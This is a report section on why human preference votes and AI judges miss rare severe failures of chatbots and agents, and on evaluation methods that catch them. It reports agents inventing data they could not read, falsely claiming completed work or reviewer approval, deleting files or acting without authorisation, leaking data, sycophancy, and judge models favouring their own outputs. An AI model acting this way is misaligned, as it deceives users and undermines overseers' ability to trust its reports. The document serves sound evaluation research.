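*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) varied which mistakes the machine made. People judged 50 short cases before and after receiving advice from a machine. One machine tended to make the same mistakes as people, and the other tended to fail where people usually succeed. On cases people found easy, advice from the second machine lowered their accuracy, so some of them must have abandoned a correct answer for one that few people would have chosen alone. On cases people found hard, the second machine helped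 them more than the first because it was more often right where they were wrong.

People can thus accept unhuman errors from a machine that isn't designed to seem human. None of these experiments compared a humanlike system with a plain one that made the same unhuman errors, so they don't show how much a humanlike style would increase acceptance.

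## Human preference scores for chatbots and agents in use

Researchers can count the errors that raters miss in an experiment, but not on a public ranking site, where nobody knows which answers were wrong and a vote from someone who missed an error counts like any other. The main site of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the site and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

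### How votes become ratings

Arena's users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An Elo rating changes after every game, so it depends partly on the order of the games. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but the skill of a fixed version of an AI model stays the same. In December 2023 the site switched from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the ratings to all the votes at once.

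Arena uses the same formula as reward models, with the ratings of the two AI models, r_A and r_B, in place of the rewards for two answers. For any set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote. The fitting program searches for the ratings that make the whole collection of votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) notes that this is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Arena then converts the ratings to an Elo-like scale.

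Because each model gets only one number, the scores sometimes can't match every head-to-head result. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 55 of 100. The best fit puts A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C. These scores predict that A beats B 55 per cent of the time and beats C 60 per cent of the time, but the actual rates were 60 and 55 per cent.

Ratings can also be unreliable when some models have been compared more often than others. The University of Michigan (2025) reports a test in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of the votes and used them to predict the rest. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system that e-sports organisers use, gave the most consistent results, especially when the numbers were uneven.

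### Adjusting for length and style

Users may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings, lists and bold type. Arena's style control adds these differences to the formula, so the chance that a user prefers A becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a difference between the two answers, such as their relative length, and each b measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The program estimates the b values together with the ratings. Suppose A's answers are longer and A beats B 60 per cent of the time, a lead of about 70 points. If the program estimates from all the votes that the extra length alone would win 55 per cent of comparisons, length accounts for about 35 of those points, and A's adjusted lead is the remaining 35.

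Arena corrects other biases in the same way. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

Style control removes the average advantage of length, whether the extra words are padding or a necessary explanation. It does not check content, so it treats two answers with the same length and formatting identically even if one is false.

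Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model different from the one it released to the public. The site said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

### The rankings in November 2026

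Arena (2026) based its text ranking of 22 November on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. On the same date, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models as agents, using 1,064,228 sessions of real work. The index combines task completion, users' praise and complaints, responses to correction, and reliability in running commands, and does not use votes between pairs of answers.

| Model | Text rating and place | Coding index and place |
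|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527, 1st | 1,291, 7th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507, 5th | 1,315, 5th |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502, 8th | 1,487, 1st |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502, 9th | 1,263, 10th |

In text, users would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Fable 5.2 only about 54 per cent of the time. In coding, Fable 5.2 is far ahead. The difference is clearest between the two versions of Fable, which are tied in text but 224 points apart in coding. Everyday chats probably make little use of what the newer version does better. The lists cover different tasks and use different measures, so this contrast cannot show that the text voters were mistaken.

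Votes track large differences in ability. In the text ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo is 346th, GPT-4 Turbo 264th and GPT-5 113th, and small models from 2023 rank last. In 2024 the organisers had experts judge a sample of comparisons and check the facts. The experts agreed with ordinary users in 72 to 83 per cent of cases, almost as often as they agreed with one another.

The ranking is less informative among models of similar ability. The top 15 text models are within 34 points of one another, so the first would beat the fifteenth only 55 per cent of the time. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 ranks 101st, ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5 is much better at difficult reasoning. Users may have liked the older model's manner, or their questions may have been too easy to show the difference.

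### How an average dilutes rare failures

Suppose agent A ruins 2 per cent of its tasks, perhaps by deleting a file, while agent B ruins none, and users prefer A in 60 per cent of the remaining comparisons. If users notice every ruined task and vote against A, A wins 0.98 × 0.60, or 58.8 per cent, of all comparisons. Its Elo lead is then about 62 points, compared with about 70 if it ruined no tasks.

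If raters notice only 30 per cent of the ruined tasks, A loses 0.6 per cent of comparisons because of them. Raters judge the other ruined tasks like ordinary ones, so A wins 0.994 × 0.60, or 59.6 per cent, of all comparisons, and its lead is 68 points. The table extends the example to agents that fail more often.

| Tasks A ruins | A's lead if raters notice all of them | A's lead if raters notice 30% |
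|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 70 |
| 2% | 62 | 68 |
| 10% | 28 | 57 |
| 16.7% | 0 | 49 |

A would have to ruin one task in six to lose its lead if raters noticed every ruined task, and more than half of its tasks if they noticed 30 per cent of the ruined ones.

More votes would not solve the problem. In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the leading model's rating has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, more than twice the number of points A loses when raters notice 30 per cent of its failures. Millions of extra votes could shrink that margin, but they would not distinguish A from an agent that ruins nothing and is slightly less pleasant to use, because both could have the same 68-point lead.

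Whether A is still the better choice depends on how much harm a ruined task does. Suppose a user gains one unit of value whenever A's work is better than B's and loses one whenever it is worse. A then gains the user an average of 0.2 units per ordinary task, or 0.196 units per task if the 2 per cent it ruins are counted as zero. If a ruined task loses the user more than about ten units, B is better. Losing an afternoon's formatting might do less harm than that, but losing a customer database would do far more.

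A defender of preference scores can reply that nobody designed them to measure tail risk, the danger of rare but severe outcomes. Chiang and colleagues describe the arena's ultimate measure as "human satisfaction". Someone choosing a chatbot for recipes and emails may need no other measure, and it would be unfair to fault the ranking for not measuring tail risk.

The reply is correct, but it also means that a high ranking is not evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone with important files. A vote also misses some of a user's satisfaction, because it records only how the user felt when voting. Anna may approve a booking on Monday and learn at the station on Sunday that it was for the wrong date.

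### Votes and factual accuracy

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena says that some aspects of quality are hard for people to judge and that votes may not reflect whether an answer is true. AI search agents checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. The model whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins the factual comparison, and these results count for 25 per cent of the combined rating by default. A model that makes no checkable claims ties with a model whose claims are accurate and beats one whose claims are false.

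In the text arena, 87 per cent of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic", so some of these errors would not matter to a user.

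Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factual accuracy. It reports that Anthropic's models were generally more popular and OpenAI's newest ones generally more accurate. Most of the top models by preference lost points as the weight on facts increased. This is partly expected, since the leaders on one measure will usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it. The weak correlation is better evidence that votes don't reflect many factual errors, though AI fact-checkers also make mistakes, which would weaken the correlation too.

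### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

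The tests before release had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because of the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes, so the case does not prove that user feedback caused the problem. It is stronger evidence about evaluation, because favourable user reactions helped a faulty model reach the public. But users complained within days, once they could compare many conversations and discuss the pattern. Flattery is also a familiar human failing, so the error was not unique to machines.

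### Experts compare AI and professional work

Expert judges with plenty of time should miss fewer errors than casual voters. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to supply tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's work with an AI model's without being told which was which.

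The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Its main strength was appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Even with expert judges, a win could therefore reflect either accuracy or appearance.

OpenAI also had experts rate how serious GPT-5's failures were. They rated about 27 per cent of its losing outputs as bad and about 3 per cent as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. GPT-5 lost roughly 60 per cent of its comparisons, so a little under 2 per cent of all its outputs were catastrophic, about the rate assumed for agent A. A fair comparison would also need the rate for the professionals, who sometimes make disastrous mistakes too.

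Newer models have done much better on the main score. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. The 29 per cent it lost could include as many catastrophic outputs as before or almost none, and only a separate count of severe failures could show which. A later version of the test by the firm Artificial Analysis replaces the expert judges with an AI model, so it runs faster but no longer tests what human experts notice.

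### Humanlike steps and invented numbers

A finished product may look right even if the agent skipped part of the work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how people and agents worked as well as what they produced. They hired 48 qualified freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Four agent setups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different language models.

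The researchers recorded every action and used a language model to group the actions into steps, each with a stated goal. People and agents shared 83 per cent of these steps and almost always took them in the same order. But people used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote code for nearly everything, including design.

Despite the similar steps, the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. Wang and colleagues measured success with programs that checked each stage of a task, so a plausible final file was not enough to pass. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the human workers found trivial. The agent could not read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another, an agent failed to extract figures from company reports the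 user had supplied, and instead used reports it found on the web.

The bill task comes close to the kind of failure this report is about. A person who couldn't read a bill would normally say so, although a dishonest one might invent the figures. The made-up spreadsheet contains no obvious sign of the failure, so a rater who didn't open the bills would have no reason to reject it. Wang and colleagues found that agents produced such work, but they did not show it to raters, so they did not measure how often people would accept it.

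The summaries of the agents' steps also did not reliably reveal that agents had made up data. A summary might repeat the user's instruction and describe a script as extracting data from receipts when the script contained made-up entries. The 83 per cent overlap may therefore overstate how similarly people and agents worked.

On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost an average of $0.94 and $2.39. When a person found the right files and the Manus agent did the analysis, the pair produced a correct result 68.7 per cent faster than the person alone. These agents are from 2025, and current ones fail less often, so the success rates are out of date.

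### When the rater sees only the result

Much of an agent's work is out of the rater's sight. In one week of 2026, sessions in Arena's agent service averaged about 16.5 tool calls, such as running a command or writing a file. If each call independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, about 8 per cent of sessions of that length would contain at least one. Only some of those mistakes would show in the final result.

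The chance that a rater catches a mistake is the chance that it leaves a visible sign in the result multiplied by the chance that the rater notices that sign. If 40 per cent of mistakes leave a visible sign and a rater notices half of those, the rater catches 20 per cent of all mistakes. A more careful rater could catch at most 40 per cent. To catch the rest, a rater would need to see the agent's actions or the files it changed.

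Comparing two agents side by side also becomes impractical. In the coding index, a typical task with Claude Fable 5.2 took an hour and cost $33.11, so few users would run every job twice to cast a vote. Arena instead assigns models to sessions at random and compares average outcomes. This prevents a model from scoring well merely because users choose it for easy jobs.

When the agent ranking began in June 2026, it used five signals:

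| Signal | What counts in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is an approval |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Command recovery | The agent recovers quickly from a failed command |
| Tool hallucination | The agent does not call tools that do not exist |

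The first three signals depend on what the user notices. The last two come from the computer, but an invented number in a spreadsheet doesn't trigger an error message. An agent that fabricated data could therefore do well on all five if the user trusted the result. Arena found cases like this in its own records. Agents usually covered every part of a multi-part request, but sometimes left one incomplete and presented the job as finished. Arena calls this "bluffing" and describes it as rarer but more consequential than an openly incomplete job.

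Two signals also had the more basic flaw of not rewarding models for avoiding mistakes. Steerability scored only how well a model responded to corrections, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Command recovery ignored sessions without errors. Arena changed both measures in the autumn of 2026 so that avoiding mistakes counts in a model's favour.

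On 8 October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that they improved from one generation to the next. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions, the agent severely misrepresented its success, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved a change. At that rate, someone who ran 50 sessions would have about a 64 per cent chance of encountering at least one severe case. A false report does not always mean that the task went wrong, but it makes it harder for the user to tell.

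A correct result can also hide a harmful method. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether three agents would leak data on 12 realistic tasks, including customer support and office work. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe on every task, and they often mishandled data in tasks they completed successfully. A customer who received the right answer would be satisfied without knowing that the agent had also sent someone else's details to the wrong person.

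### A company that doubled its output

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from software development, where a bad change can cause trouble after a reviewer has accepted it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Accepted changes per developer doubled, and AI came to write about 90 per cent of the changes. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

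If reviewers had been approving many more serious errors, reverts would probably have increased. The result is striking because each reviewer's workload had also doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI review and approve some changes, which removed some of the human checking.

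When He and colleagues compared code changes by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI waited longer for review and attracted more comments. This suggests that reviewers were not simply approving AI code without scrutiny.

The revert rate is a limited measure of quality, as the researchers acknowledge. It misses undiscovered faults, faults that developers fix without reverting the change, and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Even at a steady rate, the number of reverts would have about tripled, because the total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes, since its use was not assigned at random.

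Human review is also becoming less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI. The typical rate for AI-written changes was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. Among the contributors they call fleet operators, the share of changes formally reviewed by a second person fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent.

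## Evaluation methods that find failures raters miss

Raters miss failures for several reasons, so no single method finds them all. Raters who approve too readily need a different remedy from raters who never see what the agent did.

### Planted errors

Evaluators can plant errors among the outputs to measure how many a rater misses. But if they count only the errors caught, a rater can get a perfect score by flagging everything. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements next to the planted errors in their test of how well people work with an AI assistant. To pass, a candidate has to correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

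A test item contains only a few errors, so candidates often catch all or none of them, and d′ then can't be calculated because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. Peh and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, and they adjust false alarms the same way. If an item has five errors and five true statements, a candidate who flags all ten has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 5.5/6, so d′ is zero, the same as for a candidate who flags nothing. Flagging four errors and one true statement gives a d′ of 1.35, and flagging all five errors and no true statements gives 2.77.

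The planted errors also have to be convincing. When the researchers instructed a language model to state a falsehood about the candidate's documents, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the trap. They now use code to insert the errors after the model replies. They choose error types common in machine-written summaries, such as unsupported additions and missing facts.

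Nobody has yet shown that this scoring works on people. Peh and colleagues, who are developing the test as a commercial product, have so far tested it on simulated candidates. When they told an AI to play an over-suspicious candidate, it mostly behaved carefully instead.

Evaluators could use the same design to check raters routinely, but they would need to plant many errors. A rater who catches 8 of 20 has a hit rate of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 64 per cent. With 80 of 200, the interval narrows to about 33 to 47 per cent. Planting also makes errors more common, so raters may be more alert than with real outputs alone. Evaluators can widen the range of planted errors by including strange failures that other methods have found.

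### Checks of what the agent did

The bookings, files and sent emails an agent leaves behind often show what it did, which its final message may not. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on this evidence. Each of its 100 tasks puts an agent in a simulated company for one working day, with other language models playing its colleagues. The tasks have 566 checks in total, each naming something the agent must or must not do. After the run, a language model inspects the records, and the agent passes a task only if it meets every check for that task.

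The researchers also tested the checks. For each task, a correct reference run had to pass, and about seven deliberately wrong runs had to fail the checks meant to catch them. In these tests, 92.8 per cent of the checks caught at least one wrong run.

In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director who must rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 rebuilt the schedule and informed everyone. But in two of three runs it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved one, and the advertiser would have seen only a quick, helpful email.

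This failure was typical of the agents. On average, the eleven models passed 92.8 per cent of the checks they could meet alone with the materials provided, but only 61.3 per cent of those on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. Professionals who worked through some of the same days did about as badly on discretion, although their clock ran eight times faster than real time.

Records of the final state can still fail to show that the agent skipped a step or falsely claimed to have taken it. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) checks the log of the agent's actions for these failures. Experts write traps and rules in advance, and a program then holds long, adversarial conversations with the agent and compares its claims with the log. Over 23,500 turns in finance, healthcare and coding, this method found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the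 necessary tool, and others that skipped mandatory compliance steps without saying so.

Even a simple grader can check whether a log contains a tool call, but the check depends on experts having written the right rule. Bousetouane works for the company behind the testing program, so an independent test would be useful.

### Success on every run

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of them has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) and a 35 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Barres and colleagues therefore ran every task three times and reported how many tasks each agent solved at least once and how many it solved all three times.

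| Agent, at its highest tested effort | Success on a single run | Solved at least once in three | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Astra 6 | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |

Fable 5.2 succeeded at least once on far more tasks than Astra 6 did, but it succeeded on every attempt for slightly fewer tasks. Someone who gives an agent several attempts and keeps the best might prefer Fable, but these results are no reason to prefer it for sending emails unsupervised.

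The 73 per cent calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If Astra 6.2 had a 68.2 per cent chance of passing each task, it would solve about 97 per cent of tasks at least once and 32 per cent every time. The actual figures are closer together because it nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. On 34 per cent of tasks it passed some runs and failed others, and in half of those tasks a failing run did something the task prohibited. A user who liked the result of one run on such a task could easily be disappointed by the next.

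Agents are improving quickly at this work. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3 per cent of single runs, less than a third of Astra 6.2's rate. But three runs are too few to find rare failures, however capable the agent is. A failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs would appear in only about 3 per cent of three-run tests.

Restarting an agent from the middle of a task can reveal unreliability that a successful run hides. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) save the state of a simulation partway through and let the agent continue from there several times. From the weakest point they found, the agent completed the task in only 37.5 per cent of continuations, even with no interference. That figure is imprecise because they used eight continuations by default.

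### Less cooperative users

Agents often face unusually helpful users in tests. In *CRAB-Bench*, Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026) compared such users with more realistic ones. Four agents had to book trips that combined two flights, a hotel and an attraction. A language model played the customer, first as a generic cooperative user and then with instructions based on studies of human behavior. The realistic users wrote short replies, gave details only when asked, and corrected mistakes without helping the agent recover.

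The researchers checked the final bookings against the customer's requirements. They checked the conversation separately, using rules such as one requiring the agent to charge the price it had stated.

| Agent | Correct bookings, generic → realistic users | Conversation checks passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% → 73% | 79% → 79% | 75% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% → 62% | 62% → 60% | 52% → 32% |
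| GLM-5 | 76% → 56% | 70% → 65% | 64% → 44% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 47% → 28% | 63% → 63% | 45% → 20% |

Correct bookings fell by 17 to 39 per cent of their earlier level, while the conversation scores barely changed. The agents also admitted fewer mistakes to the realistic users, although they cancelled bookings about twice as often or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of admitted errors fell from 2.7 to 0.3 per cent. People who judged these agents by their manner might therefore have missed the decline, but this is an inference because no people rated the conversations.

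The simulated user gave up early in a quarter of the booking failures. Real customers do this too, but perhaps less often. The four agents are also older than today's best agents, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

Changing the request also had a large effect. The agents solved 27 to 62 per cent of tasks with a fixed departure date but 8 to 33 per cent of those with a flexible one. The number of options was similar, but a flexible date created more dependencies between the bookings. A customer might expect flexibility to make the job easier and so not think to test it.

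Agarwal and colleagues varied the user's personality and found that the pass rate on one customer-support task was 50 per cent for some personalities and 100 per cent for others. They ran only 19 simulations across five tasks, so chance could explain the difference. None of these tests can show how an agent will behave under conditions the evaluator did not vary.

### Contradictions and adversarial search

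An evaluator can find some errors without knowing the correct answer. If the railway program tells Anna that the last train leaves at 23.10, and tells another customer that no train leaves after 23.00 that night, at least one answer is wrong. A rater who saw only one reply would have no reason to doubt it.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess engines. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board should not change who is winning. Playing the only legal move should not change it either. The engine Leela values positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The researchers generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared Leela's valuation of each with its valuation of a rotated or mirrored version. The valuations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of cases.

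Another check was whether Leela's valuation stayed the same after the move it recommended was played. In a position from a master-level game, it recommended a rook move for Black, then lowered its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 per cent to zero. The move allowed White to force checkmate.

Random sampling finds few such cases in a strong engine, so the researchers also tried adversarial search, which looks for failures deliberately. Their program repeatedly altered the positions that had produced the largest contradictions. It found differences above 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of positions, compared with 0.05 per cent for random sampling at the same engine strength. The attack on the Go program KataGo applied a similar strategy to whole games. Because adversarial search targets failures, its results do not measure how often users would encounter them.

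Consistency checks can reveal errors that few people would make. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail based on the original record but granted it based on a worse one. Either decision could have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't see the other.

Reducing one kind of contradiction in a model's answers does not necessarily reduce others. In one study, researchers had GPT-4 forecast future events and checked whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100 per cent. Prompting it to consider both questions together cut the share of large discrepancies from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the share of large discrepancies between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. A developer who trained a model to pass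 a few known checks could therefore overestimate its consistency.

A system can also be consistently wrong. If the railway program ignored public holidays, it might give Anna the same wrong time however she phrased her question.

### Training judges and combining their verdicts

Training may help judges catch more errors from the same evidence. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson on spotting AI-generated images by signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. Their ability to tell real images from generated ones (d′) rose by 0.36, and their overall tendency to call images generated (criterion) did not change significantly. In some earlier studies, training had made people more suspicious of real images too.

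Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 on real images, but they appear to have misread their regression. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the lesson and a second set after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The reported gains come from the interaction between order and time, which in this design reflects how much harder one set was than the other. Averaging the two groups' gains removes the difference in difficulty and leaves a rise of about 5.5 points overall, with 8 on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. The problem does not affect the d′ result, which already averages over both orders.

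The analysts were judging identity, and they took the second test right after the lesson. Whether similar training helps people find wrong answers is unknown. Unlike waxy skin in a picture, a wrong dose can look exactly like a right one.

Berger and colleagues propose another option, in which a person and an AI system decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. They recombined existing decisions from their ten datasets and found that this method would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It would need a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

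But the method was worse at catching the AI's errors. The combined decision was correct about 12 percentage points less often than advised people were when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more often when it was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

A simple model shows why this matters for accurate systems. Suppose two people must both disagree with an AI to overturn its answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other and of the AI. They will overturn 49 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 9 per cent of its right ones. This raises accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent if the AI is right 77 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 99 to 91 per cent if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time.

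In Berger and colleagues' data, people also struggled with many of the cases that AI got wrong. The second person chose the right answer in 71 per cent of disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. An evaluator looking for failures would do better to check the evidence in each disagreement than to settle it by majority.

### What automatic judges get wrong

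Language models can grade far more outputs than people can, but they also miss errors. Barres and colleagues gave five models full transcripts of 446 runs, including every tool call but not the task's checks, and had them judge whether the agent had handled the day well. In the table, a failed run is one that missed at least one check, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Judge | Failed runs it rejected | Passed runs it rejected | d′ | c |
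|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | +1.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22% | 3% | 1.11 | +1.33 |
| Astra 6.2 | 69% | 30% | 1.02 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 13% | 0.82 | +0.72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 14% | 0.56 | +0.80 |

Astra 6.2 caught three times as many failures as Fable 5.2 because it had a lower threshold for rejecting a run. Its sensitivity was no higher. All five were less sensitive than Ruth (d′ = 1.68), the weaker of the two invented raters.

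The transcripts contained the evidence, so the judges either failed to use it or disagreed about what it meant. When they accepted a failed run, they did not mention the missed check in their explanations in 47 per cent of cases. In another 39 per cent, they described the act that the check prohibited and approved of it. These percentages cover only checks that human reviewers had consistently rated as fair. The judges accepted the two television runs with the premature offer on all 30 readings.

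Some judges also favoured their own model, even though the transcripts did not name it. Astra 6.2 caught 33 percentage points fewer of its own failures, after adjusting for how hard each model's failures were to catch. The gap was 25 points for Gemini and 24 for Grok, while the two Claude models showed no clear bias. Bousetouane notes that earlier research also found that automatic judges favour longer answers and answers in a particular position.

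Specific checks make the task much easier. The benchmark's official judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, uses them. Its rulings matched those of individual human reviewers 92.9 per cent of the time when the reviewers had not seen its verdicts, compared with 90.4 per cent agreement between two reviewers.

The judge's remaining errors still tended to be lenient. After discussion, two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 runs. The judge's overall verdict differed from theirs on eight runs, all of which it had passed and they had failed. Those eight were 11 per cent of the runs it had passed. If the same share of Astra 6.2's passes were rejected, its single-run score would fall from 68 to about 61 per cent. Barres and colleagues do not make this correction because the reviewed runs came from two other models, mostly on earlier versions of the tasks.

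Asking the judge again would not reveal this leniency. It gave the same verdict all three times on 98.1 per cent of runs, so it would usually repeat its mistakes.

### Where human preference is the right measure

Evaluators of taste and tone want to know how people react. If most readers find a condolence letter cold, checking its facts can't show that they are mistaken. Readers may also disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60 per cent of users enjoy a playful assistant and the rest dislike it, a single ranking will favour playfulness for everyone, so separate results for different groups would be more informative.

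Usefulness is also partly for the user to judge. Only Anna knows whether an explanation was too technical for her, or whether a summary left out what she needed for a meeting. But usefulness also depends on accuracy, and her opinion may not reflect that.

People also have to decide what counts as a failure. The model judges saw the offer to the advertiser and often called it reasonable, but the researchers who wrote the task had decided that the sales manager must approve it first. Reviewers then rated the checks for fairness, and 501 of their 562 ratings were favourable. This process took more time and knowledge of the job than a quick vote between two answers.

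Preference and severe failures need separate scores, because in a single average a pleasant manner can offset an occasional ruined task. Peh and colleagues cap a candidate's result for a serious failure, however good the rest of the work is. An evaluator could similarly exclude agents that fail severely too often and let users choose among the rest.
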